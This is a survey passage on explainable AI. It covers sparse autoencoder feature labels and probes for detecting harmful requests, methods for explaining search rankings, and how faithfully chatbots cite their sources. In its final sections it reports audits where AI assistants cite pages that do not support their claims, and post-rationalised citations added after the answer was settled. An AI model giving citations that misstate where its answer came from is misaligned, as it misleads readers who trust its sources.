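The benchmark took its concepts from the labels of the sparse autoencoder features, so a score of 0.695 means that features often failed to respond as their labels suggest. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the feature that best separated 144 training examples, the score rose to 0.917. Much of the failure lay in the labels, which they say often describe single words and miss more abstract ideas.

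A language model usually writes these labels. It is given texts on which the feature is highly active, often alongside others on which the feature is inactive, and describes what the active texts have in common. The resulting label can be wrong. In one example from Kantamneni and colleagues, a feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a reader searching the labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

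Another label was correct but incomplete, because it left out the feature's dependence on language. The feature for "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French, and it didn't respond to the French phrase for "living room". A feature labelled "requests for dangerous instructions" could have the same limitation, and an engineer who trusted the label would leave users of other languages unmonitored.

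A label can also accurately describe a feature that is irrelevant to the task. One feature that responded to strings of numbers helped to identify headlines from the Obama years, with an AUROC of 0.782. The label is useful here because an engineer can see from it that the detector relies on a coincidental pattern in the data.

Researchers can test a feature's label by asking a language model to predict, from the label alone, how active the feature will be on new texts. But averaging the scores for these predictions across features makes an autoencoder look more interpretable than it is. Smith and colleagues point out that the average gives a feature active on a tenth of all tokens the same weight as one that is almost never active, and that the very frequent features often seem uninterpretable. They recommend weighting each feature by how often it is active, which better reflects what an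 engineer would see on a typical prompt.

### Finding concepts nobody specified

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) accepts the negative results but argues that they apply only to tasks where the concept is known in advance, such as detection and steering. If the concept is harmful intent, for example, people can collect examples of it and train a linear probe on them directly. The probe has access to all the information in $h$, and a reconstruction of $h$ can't contain more than that. Sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding unknown concepts, such as what distinguishes the requests that a detector wrongly flags.

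Their main example is HypotheSAEs, a method that the same five researchers had introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). It searches a set of texts for concepts that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. It first trains a sparse autoencoder on embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts. A regression that sets most of its weights to zero then selects the few features that best predict the outcome. Finally, a language model describes each selected feature in words, and the description becomes a hypothesis. For headlines, the hypotheses included that mentioning surprise or shock raises engagement and that asking the reader a question directly lowers it.

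The last step relies on labels, with all their faults. Movva and colleagues proved how much a bad label can cost. Let $Z$ be 1 when the feature is active and $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the text contains the concept named in the label. Let $Y$ be the outcome, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The predictive power of the feature is the difference it makes to the average outcome,

$$S(Z) = \left|\, \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0] \,\right|$$

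and $S(\hat{Z})$ is the same quantity for the concept. Then

$$S(\hat{Z}) \ge S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1-\min(\text{recall},\, \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\, \Pr[Z=0])}$$

Precision here is the share of texts with the concept that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that contain the concept. If the feature and the concept each occur in 5 per cent of texts, and precision and recall are both 0.9, then $\delta$ is about 0.11. A feature with a predictive power of 0.30 then guarantees at least 0.19 for the concept. If precision and recall are only 0.6, $\delta$ is 0.42, which is more than 0.30, so there is no guarantee. The concept may still predict the outcome, but someone has to test whether it does.

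That check is easy in this setting, and Peng and colleagues make it central to their argument. Once the method has proposed a concept, a language model can label which texts contain it, and the researcher can use those labels to test the hypothesis without using the feature again. If the feature is unreliable, the researcher wastes effort on a bad hypothesis, whereas a detector built on that feature lets through every harmful request the feature misses.

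HypotheSAEs produced 60 hypotheses about headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews, and 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. On artificial datasets with known answers, its F1 score was at least 0.06 higher. It also cost less than a tenth as much as recent methods that rely entirely on a language model. A significant hypothesis still only describes a correlation, so it would take an experiment to find out whether adding surprise to a headline wins more clicks.

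The division between known and unknown concepts explains the results well, but it doesn't settle whether sparse autoencoders are needed to discover unknown concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues examined this question in two cases. In one, a dataset for telling AI-written text from human text, a feature that responded mainly to full stops reached an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The researchers could have learned the same from a linear probe, which responded most strongly to punctuation when run over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

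The second case was a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One feature flagged ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical, and logistic regression flagged many of them too. By a majority vote of three language models, about a quarter of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was more accurate than logistic regression, which had learned from the bad labels. But the two had about the same accuracy overall, so the feature must have done worse than logistic regression on the correctly labelled sentences.

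A list of features can reveal several accidental patterns, while a linear probe gives one mixed signal that mostly reveals the strongest. Features are also quick to look up, because there are public libraries of labelled features. For the engineer, this suggests using features to inspect the training data and the detector's mistakes, and a linear probe to judge the requests.

### Developments since the negative results

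Much of the newer work on sparse autoencoders takes this approach. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses features to find differences between the answers of different chatbots. Its co-author Neel Nanda was also a senior author of both the DeepMind report and the study of 113 tasks. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs to account for variables the researcher already knows about when selecting features. This could help an engineer find what separates harmful requests from harmless ones, apart from the datasets they came from. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a visual tool that relates features to a classifier's predictions and errors. Other researchers have applied the approach to medical text and to the models behind search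 engines.

The evidence for steering has also improved. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that sparse autoencoders had done poorly in *AxBench* because their features were badly labelled, so they labelled features with data from people. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which it was active and found the tag that best matched this share. Features chosen this way steered almost as well as LoRA fine-tuning had in the original benchmark, but not as well as prompting. Some of the gain may come from easier concepts, because they kept only the best matches between features and tags, whereas *AxBench* had sampled its 500 concepts from a general list. The method also needs examples that people have already labelled, and the main attraction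 of sparse autoencoders is that they learn features without them.

Researchers now propose to judge the field partly by whether its methods beat strong baselines. Orgad and colleagues cite *AxBench* and include in their checklist that a method should do better than prompting and fine-tuning.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features reveal specific cues of AI-written text, which make strong classifiers. An engineer can read these cues and reject any that look accidental, like the full stops in the older dataset. The resulting detector may not beat a linear probe trained on the same cleaned data, since sparse autoencoders have mostly done worse in that comparison so far.

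## Explaining the order of search results

A search engine has to put documents in order, so each document's place depends on the others, whereas a detector of harmful requests can score each message by itself. A page can fall from first to second when someone publishes a better one, even if its own text and score stay the same. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022, since updated) distinguishes pointwise explanations, which explain one document's score, from pairwise ones, which explain why one document is above another, and listwise ones, which explain the whole order.

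People might want these explanations for different tasks. A search engineer wants to know why the engine ranks bad pages near the top and what to change, while a searcher only has to decide which result to open.

### Word matching and neural ranking

BM25, a formula from the 1990s that is still a standard baseline, scores a document $d$ by the query words it contains:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{2.2\,\text{tf}}{\text{tf} + 1.2\,(0.25 + 0.75\,|d|/L)}$$

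Here $\text{tf}$ is how often the word $t$ occurs in the document, $\text{idf}(t)$ is a weight that is larger for rarer words, $|d|$ is the document's length and $L$ is the average length. The constants in the formula have their usual values. In a document of average length, the first occurrence of a word adds its weight to the score, and the second adds 0.375 times that weight.

Neural rankers can match meanings as well as words. A dense retriever turns the query and each document into separate vectors (embeddings) and ranks documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. A cross-encoder processes the query and a document together, which is slower, so engineers mostly use it to rerank the top results of a faster method.

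Take the query "fix dripping tap" and three documents of average length, with weights of 2 for "fix", 5 for "dripping" and 3 for "tap". (All figures for this query are illustrative.)

| Document | BM25 score | Neural score |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Fix a dripping tap in under ten minutes" | 10 | 0.95 |
| B: "Replace the washer to stop a leaking faucet" | 0 | 0.90 |
| C: "Fix a loose tap on a dance shoe" | 5 | 0.20 |

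The neural ranker's order, A, B, C, is better than BM25's, A, C, B. But if the neural ranker only reorders the pages BM25 has found, B will never reach it, and no explanation of the neural ranker will show why B is missing.

### Adding words until BM25 agrees

One way to explain a neural ranker's order is to find a query for which BM25 would produce the same order. In *Interpreting search result rankings through intent modeling* (2018), Singh and Anand proposed a method known as IntentEXS, which explains a ranking with a set of words and a simple ranker that uses them. According to the survey *Explainable Information Retrieval* (2022), the method picks the words with a greedy search that tries to preserve as many of the neural ranker's pairwise preferences as possible.

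With the original query, BM25 gets two of the three pairs right, because it puts A above both B and C. Adding "faucet", with a weight of 6, lifts B above C, so all three pairs are right. If "washer" is equally rare, adding it works just as well. The surrogate therefore reproduces the order without showing which of the two words affected the neural ranker's order, or whether either did. An engineer who saw only the query with "faucet" added would still conclude that the neural ranker had treated the query as being about plumbing.

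Llordes, Ganguly and colleagues (2023), in *Explain like I am BM25*, apply the idea to searches of a full collection. Their "equivalent query" $Q^+$ is the set of words that makes BM25's top ten most similar to the neural ranker's:

$$Q^+ = \arg\max_{Q' \subset V}\; \omega\big(\text{BM25's top ten for } Q',\ \text{neural top ten for } Q\big)$$

$V$ is the vocabulary of the neural ranker's top ten documents, and $\omega$ measures how similar two lists are. Trying every set of words would take too long, so the program starts from an empty query, adds or removes one word at a time, and returns to earlier queries when further changes stop looking promising. The resulting query may omit words from the original.

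The measure of fidelity was rank-biased overlap (RBO), which compares two lists at every depth and gives the top positions more weight. A higher value means more similar lists. BM25 with the original query had an RBO of only 0.10 to 0.12 with five neural rankers that are now several years old. The equivalent queries raised it to 0.49 to 0.52. The two top-ten lists went from sharing about three documents to sharing six or seven.

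The added words can reveal how rankers differ. For a query about the most popular food in Switzerland, the equivalent query included "vacherin" for one ranker and a shortened form of "Appenzeller" for another. Both are Swiss cheeses.

In another example, BM25 returned the same ten documents as the neural ranker for a question about durable medical equipment. Llordes and colleagues call this an effective explanation, but the documents were in a very different order (the RBO was only 0.21), so the equivalent query left the ranking mostly unexplained. Finding an equivalent query takes about six seconds on average, which an engineer can tolerate but a searcher probably won't.

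### Explaining each pair with simple rules

Researchers in information retrieval have written down rules, called axioms, that a good ranking should follow. One is that if two documents are equally long, the one with more occurrences of the query word should come first. Völske, Bondarenko and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, applied 20 such rules to pairs of documents. For a given query, each rule yields a vote for one of the documents or an abstention. They loosened the conditions, for example by treating lengths within 10 per cent of each other as equal, because otherwise the rules would hardly ever apply.

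The rule about occurrences ranks C above B because C contains two query words and B contains none. A rule that rewards words close in meaning to the query could rank B higher because of "leaking" and "faucet". A rule that rewards documents with every query word ranks neither higher. The neural ranker put B first, so a pairwise explanation would be that similarity of meaning outweighed exact matches.

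To learn how much each rule counts, Völske and colleagues trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict from the votes how the ranker orders each pair. Fidelity is the share of held-out pairs that the forest orders as the ranker does, and guessing would score 0.5. The table gives results with a separate forest for each query.

| Ranker | News articles | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
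| BM25 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Neural rankers older than BERT | 0.67–0.72 | not tested |
| BERT rankers | not tested | 0.59–0.61 |

Fidelity for one BERT ranker fell to 0.54 with other ways of grouping the pairs. Fidelity for randomly shuffled rankings stayed below 0.52, so the rules explain something about every ranker, but little about the BERT ones.

The result for BM25 helps to interpret the others because we know its formula completely. Even so, the rules got only 64 per cent of its pairs right on web pages, so much of the shortfall must come from the rules rather than from anything mysterious in the neural rankers. For instance, a vote doesn't record by how much one document beats another. Pairs with nearly equal scores were the hardest to explain, and pairs with very different scores were much easier.

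The forest's explanation can also be wrong. PL2, an older formula, scores documents only on exact matches, but two rules about similarity of meaning were among the three most important for explaining its largest score differences. Documents with many exact matches probably also contain many related words, so the rules predicted PL2's order without describing how it works. With 128 trees of up to 20 levels, the forest is too large to read, so people can read only a list of how important each rule was.

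### Sharing credit for the whole list

Search engines often combine many numerical features of a page. Suppose a ranker adds up three of them for our documents:

| Document | Word match | Meaning match | Written in English | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

A faithful explanation of B's score would attribute most of it to the page being in English. But all three pages are in English, so language doesn't affect their order. An engineer who averaged such explanations over the list would wrongly conclude that language was the main factor in the ranking.

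Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, avoid this by applying the Shapley value to the list. To remove a feature, they replace it in every document with the same value, taken from other data, and rank the documents again. If $\pi$ is the original order and $\pi_S$ is the order when only the features in the set $S$ remain, the value of $S$ is

$$v(S) = \tau(\pi, \pi_S)$$

where $\tau$ is Kendall's tau, the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the number of pairs. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

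Word match alone gives A, C, B, which has two pairs right and one wrong, so its value is 1/3. Meaning match alone gives the full order and a value of 1. Language alone leaves the documents tied, with a value of 0, and never changes the order when added to the other features, so its credit is 0. The other two share the rest:

$$\phi_{\text{word}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(\tfrac{1}{3}-0\right)+(1-1)\right]=\tfrac{1}{6}, \qquad \phi_{\text{meaning}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-0)+\left(1-\tfrac{1}{3}\right)\right]=\tfrac{5}{6}$$

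An engineer can change the value function to ask a different question, such as what determined one document's position or the top ten results.

Heuss and colleagues first tested the method on a ranker of job candidates that they had written by hand, so they knew its faults. The ranker adds up scores for skills, experience and grades, then multiplies the total by 0.1 if the candidate doesn't meet the job's requirements. It exempts graduates of one university from that penalty and multiplies the totals of graduates of another by 0.7. In one list of four candidates, the 0.7 multiplier lowers the highest total from 2.27 to 1.59, which puts that candidate in third place.

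When every candidate met the requirements, RankingSHAP correctly gave meeting them almost no credit, while ordinary SHAP values for individual candidates still ranked it as the most important feature. RankingSHAP was also the only one of three methods to give the university more credit when the list included the disadvantaged graduate. But it also gave the university more credit in a list of candidates from several countries, where the ranker legitimately used the university to account for different grading scales. An engineer can use the university's credit to spot an unusual list, but someone still has to look at the candidates to find out whether the cause is bias.

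They then tested RankingSHAP on two public datasets with 46 and 136 numerical features, using rankers made of decision trees instead of language models. On average, RankingSHAP placed the three most important features 0.1 and 0.7 places away from their reference positions, compared with 2.7 and 24.1 places for averaged SHAP values of the top five documents. The reference positions came from a more heavily sampled estimate of the same quantity that RankingSHAP estimates, so the test measures how well the method approximates its own definition of importance, which the other methods weren't designed to match.

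*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) uses a different value function, NDCG, which measures the quality of a ranking by adding up the relevance of its documents, with less weight for lower positions, and dividing by the best possible total. If the ranking is A, B, C and only A and B are relevant, swapping B and C lowers NDCG from 1 to 0.92 but Kendall's tau from 1 to 0.33. NDCG suits an engineer who cares mainly about relevant pages near the top, while tau suits one who wants to account for every change of order. NDCG requires relevance judgements, or scores from the ranker in their place.

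In *RankSHAP*, Chowdhury and colleagues claim that RankingSHAP breaks the axioms that justify the Shapley value. RankingSHAP's designers say it inherits those axioms, and they seem to be right, because a Shapley value satisfies them whatever value function it uses. Chowdhury and colleagues also describe RankingSHAP as fitting a surrogate with a different error formula, which isn't how its designers define it.

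### What fidelity means in each test

All of these methods report something like fidelity, but the numbers aren't comparable.

| Explanation | What the test measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent query | RBO between BM25's top ten and the neural top ten | 0.49–0.52 |
| Retrieval rules | Share of held-out pairs in the right order (0.5 is chance) | 0.54–0.72 for neural rankers |
| RankingSHAP | Average error in the positions of the top three features | 0.1–0.7 places |
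| RankSHAP | Kendall's tau between the original order and one rebuilt from word scores (0 is chance) | 0.56–0.60 for neural top tens |

Fidelity is measured differently for the two methods, so a score of 0.55 would be close to worthless for the rules but fairly good for RankSHAP. RankSHAP's tau of 0.59 means that about 80 per cent of pairs are in the right order, which looks much better than the rules' results for BERT rankers. But RankSHAP is tested only on the ten documents it has just explained, while the rules are tested on pairs left out of training, from up to a thousand results. When RankSHAP explained a hundred documents, its tau for a BERT ranker fell from 0.59 to 0.39.

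Pandian, Ganguly and MacAvaney (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Neural Rankers*, propose comparing rankers while keeping the explanation method fixed. They remove pieces of each document to find those that most affect its score, and treat these as its rationale. Then they cut every document down to its rationale and have the ranker order the documents again. The average Kendall's tau between the two orders, which they call mean rank correlation, is a version of the sufficiency test for lists. In our example, we might check whether "dripping tap", "leaking faucet" and "loose tap" are still ranked A, B, C. A second measure, mean explanation relevance, compares the rationales with passages that people judged relevant, so it is closer to plausibility.

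On short web passages, the most effective ranker, MonoElectra, had an NDCG of 0.746 and a mean rank correlation of 0.417 when the rationale was one sentence. ColBERT had a lower NDCG, 0.690, but the highest correlation, 0.450. Pandian and colleagues conclude that the most effective ranker isn't necessarily the most explainable. The passages averaged only 3.4 sentences, so a one-sentence rationale kept nearly a third of the text and still changed the order considerably. A low correlation might mean that the ranker is hard to explain, or that removing sentences is a poor way to explain it, and the measure can't distinguish between the two. The correlation also tends to rise as rationales get longer, since they come closer to being the whole document.

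### Reading relevance inside the model

The methods above don't need access to the ranker's internals. Since 2025, several groups have looked inside retrieval models, partly with sparse autoencoders. These have mostly lost to simpler methods as detectors, but dense retrieval suits them better in one respect, because the similarity of two vectors is a sum. If $z(q)$ and $z(d)$ are the feature lists of the query and the document, scaled to length 1, then

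$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \sum_i z_i(q)\, z_i(d)$$

and each shared feature contributes a known amount. Suppose the query has 0.8 for "plumbing" and 0.6 for "repair", B has 0.90 for "plumbing" and 0.44 for "repair", and C has 0.90 for "footwear" and 0.44 for "repair". "Repair" contributes 0.26 to both documents, so it can't explain their order. "Plumbing" adds 0.72 to B and nothing to C, and accounts for the whole difference.

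*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) ranks medical documents in this way. It trains the autoencoder to reconstruct the embeddings and to bring a query's features close to those of its relevant documents. It reports that the features remain useful on collections left out of training. Because the features produce the ranking, their contributions to it are exact. However, they explain the new ranking, which may differ from the original retriever's.

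*Xetrieval* (2026) uses one set of features for queries and documents and has a language model label them. If the labels are right, an engineer can read what connects a query to a document. Even with correct labels, features are of little use here if reconstructing the embeddings from them changes the search results. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) measured how much retrieval performance remains after reconstruction for a retriever called SimLM, and *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) found that a newer embedding model largely kept its retrieval behaviour after reconstruction.

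The second of these also proposes a change an engineer can make. Search engines often expand a query with related words. The method traces which features this expansion alters, then uses the informative ones to steer the query's representation directly. This is useful only if it improves results more than adding a related word, such as "faucet", to the query.

Other researchers trace how a ranker computes relevance. *MechIR* (2025) is a software package for activation patching in retrieval models, which gives stronger evidence than a probe can. An engineer might add "dripping" to the end of document C, add filler of the same length to another copy, and run the ranker on both. Copying one component's activations from the first run into the second shows how much of the change in score that component accounts for.

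*Pathway to Relevance* (2025) traces such effects from component to component in a cross-encoder and concludes that it implements a semantic variant of BM25. In such a variant, "faucet" could count as a partial match for "tap". If other rankers work similarly, BM25 with related words added to the query is a more sensible surrogate for them than it first appears. *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (2025) applies activation patching to language models that judge relevance.

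Nijasure and colleagues (2025), whose work Saha and colleagues review, studied three language-model rerankers fine-tuned with small sets of added weights. Changing the attention layers improved ranking more than changing the other main layers, and changing both worked best. This is the most practical finding about such rerankers because it suggests where an engineer should spend a limited fine-tuning budget. Saha and colleagues caution that the results cover only the top ten documents, although the test queries have about 95 relevant ones on average.

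Engineers can find some of a ranker's faults without examining its internals. Saha and colleagues also describe experiments from 2022 in which adding irrelevant text to a document usually lowered its BM25 score but often raised its score from neural rankers. Engineers can test a new ranker for this weakness before publishers learn to exploit it.

### What searchers do with explanations

In the user study for RankSHAP, 30 people saw sets of five passages with bar charts of word scores. They tried to put the passages in the ranker's order and guess the query.

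| Word scores from | Agreement with the ranker's order (tau) | Similarity of guessed query (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| RankSHAP | 0.56 | 0.69 |

RankSHAP did best, but its lead was smaller than Chowdhury and colleagues state. They report improvements over the next best method of 19.1 per cent for the order and at least 30.9 per cent for the query, but the improvements calculated from these scores are about 8 and 19 per cent. Each method was used on only about 60 sets of passages, so the difference in tau may be due to chance. The task is also closer to an engineer's than a searcher's, since searchers already know their query and don't need to predict the order.

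*Evaluating Search System Explainability with Psychometrics and Crowdsourcing* (2022) had people search with either a system with explanations or an ordinary one. People rated the system with explanations higher for explainability (0.67 against 0.44). They took slightly longer per task with it (11.97 minutes against 11.41) and entered more queries (3.45 against 2.54). The study counts the shorter time per query as greater efficiency, but the extra queries might mean that people explored more or that each search helped them less.

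*Local Explanations for Clinical Search Engine results* (2021) compared five clinical search engines, two of which added explanatory sentences to the results. Both health professionals and other users tended to rank those two higher for trust and search experience. Across all participants, the difference in search experience was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the difference in trust was not (p = 0.29). These rankings reflect users' preferences, so they don't show whether the explanations help clinicians find better evidence.

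Searchers may not want an explanation. Juneja, Lamba and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations*, interviewed people without technical backgrounds and found that they didn't always look for explanations or understand them. The participants mostly wanted explanations for complex and critical tasks, and found Google's explanations too obvious. Someone with a dripping tap can see from its title that document A is about dripping taps, and loses little by opening the wrong page. Someone choosing between medical treatments has more reason to ask why a page came first, but word scores would only show what the page is about, not whether to believe it.

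## Answers that cite their sources

With a search engine, users have to open the results and find the answer themselves. Chatbots with web search do this for them and return a written answer with numbered links. They use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches for passages that match the question, ranks them with methods like those in the previous section, and puts the best few into the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer that depends on the question, the passages and what it learned in training.

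Readers naturally take the links as an explanation of where the answer came from. Suppose someone asks how tall a lighthouse is, and the system answers "41 metres" with a link to a page. Whether the page supports that answer is a separate question from whether the model used the page to produce it.

| | The page gives the height as 41 metres | The page doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The model used the page | Sound citation | The model misread the page |
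| The model used something else | Correct citation, but a false account of where the answer came from | Wrong on both counts |

Some systems write the answer first and then search for pages that support it, so their links can't show what the model used. Others give the model passages to read but add the links in a separate search afterwards, which has the same problem. In a third design, the model writes the links as part of the answer. These links might reflect what the model used, but the design doesn't guarantee it, because the model predicts them like any other text.

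### Whether the source supports the sentence

Early evidence on whether cited pages support the answers comes from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They put 1,450 queries to four engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat) and had 34 annotators compare the answers with the cited pages. They measured citation recall, the share of sentences that the citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support their sentence. For example, in an answer with four sentences, the first might cite two pages that both support it, the second one page that supports it, the third one page that doesn't, and the fourth nothing. Recall would be 2 out of 4 and precision 3 out of 4. On average, the four engines had a recall of 51.5 per cent and a precision of 74.5 per cent.

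Liu and colleagues also found a strong negative correlation (−0.96) between precision and how helpful the answers seemed. They suspect that engines which copied closely from web pages cited accurately but included more irrelevant text. This explanation is a guess, since they compared only four engines.

Those results date from early 2023, but newer audits still find many unsupported sentences. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of answers contained something that the cited sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported. If unsupported statements occurred independently, only 17 per cent of answers with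 five statements would be fully supported. Just over half of the answers were, so unsupported statements must cluster in some answers, unless the answers were very short.

In June and July 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news, for a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports serious sourcing problems in a third of the answers. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, gives the figure as 31 per cent and names the assistants as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

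Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, audited "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. They gave 130 research questions to 14 models. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. A language model made the last two checks. The table shows seven of the models.

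| Model | Link works (%) | Page is on the topic (%) | Page supports the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

A reader who clicks a link to see whether it looks right will therefore nearly always accept the citation, often wrongly. More searching seemed to make the problem worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (mostly searches and page visits) from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. They think the models fail to keep each fact linked to the page it came from.

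But these scores are probably too low. A citation at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant it to cover. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about. If deeper searches led to longer passages with fewer links, the rule for counting citations would alone explain part of the decline.

Other audits report quite different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit by researchers at Salesforce and Microsoft, reports citation accuracy of 40 to 80 per cent across systems. Results vary so much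 with the system and the counting rules that these audits don't show how far citations have improved since 2023. They all show that a reader can't assume a cited page supports the sentence.

Retrieval seems able to fix the separate problem of invented sources. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations that a clinical search tool gave in response to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They didn't check whether the references supported the tool's clinical claims, which is where the audits above found most of the faults.

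### Citations added after the answer was settled

A citation can pass all these checks and still misrepresent where the answer came from. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can state this without reading any document, then find a passage that agrees and cite it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation. They count a citation as faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced it.

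The output looks the same either way, so the researchers designed a test that changes the input. They used questions that people had typed into Google and Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to cite retrieved documents. Suppose the model answers that the emperor penguin is the biggest penguin and cites a document. The researchers would then add the cited phrase, "emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and run the model again. Those two words give no information about size, so a model that cites what it used should ignore them.

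| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it for the phrase (%) |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12 |
| Document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57 |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 55 |

The figure for random documents is based on 936 runs in which the model repeated its original statement. The model cited the altered document in 116 of them.

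Wallat and colleagues measured how often a model cites a document after someone plants a phrase in it. Most documents contain no planted phrases, so the test doesn't measure how many citations lack faithfulness, which their abstract gives as up to 57 per cent. A relevant document about penguins with "emperor penguin" added may also look like real support. The document the model first cited was still in the prompt, so the model may have taken the answer from there and cited the altered document as well. The result is better evidence that the model chooses citations partly by matching words than that it answered from memory.

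Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to the method and found a lower rate of unfaithful citations, about one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. They also compared an ordinary chat model with three search agents made by training it further with rewards for correct final answers. The agents post-rationalised about as often as the original model, and one did so slightly more often. A model can earn the full reward without citing faithfully, so there was little reason to expect an improvement.

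Evidence from inside a model also suggests that citation relies on word matching. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) traces what determines whether a model attaches a citation when it answers simple factual questions, and concludes that this depends heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the passage mentions the same person or thing as the answer.

### Measuring what the model used

If the model's own citations are unreliable, one can instead measure how much each passage influences the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this by removing parts of the retrieved text, usually sentences, and computing how the probability of the original answer changes, without having the model write a new one.

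Let $v$ be a list with a 1 for each sentence kept and a 0 for each one removed, and let $f(v)$ be the probability of the original answer. The program draws $n$ such lists at random, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half. It then converts each probability to a logit,

$$g(v) = \log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$$

and fits a linear surrogate with one weight $w_i$ per sentence by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(g(v_j) - b - w\cdot v_j\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

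The penalty, with $\lambda = 0.01$, pushes the weights of unimportant sentences to exactly zero. The remaining weights are the explanation. The method is similar to LIME, but it uses sentences instead of words and weights every variant equally.

Suppose the retrieved text about the lighthouse has three sentences: A, "The tower is 41 metres tall", B, "The lamp sits just below the roof, at 38 metres", and C, "The last keeper kept goats". (The figures are illustrative.)

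| Sentences kept | Probability of "41 metres" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.95 | 3 |
| A, C | 0.73 | 1 |
| B, C | 0.12 | −2 |
| C | 0.02 | −4 |

Removing C as well changes none of these values. Removing B lowers the probability by 0.22 when A is present and by 0.10 when it isn't, but it lowers the logit by 2 in both cases, so the surrogate predicts logits. When fitted to all eight combinations, the surrogate gives A a weight of 4.96, B 1.96 and C 0. Without the penalty, A and B would get 5 and 2. The model relied mainly on A and to a lesser extent on B.

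Eight combinations are easy to run, but real contexts have too many to run them all. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that 32 random combinations are usually enough, because an answer tends to depend on only a few sentences. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for nearly all the effect.

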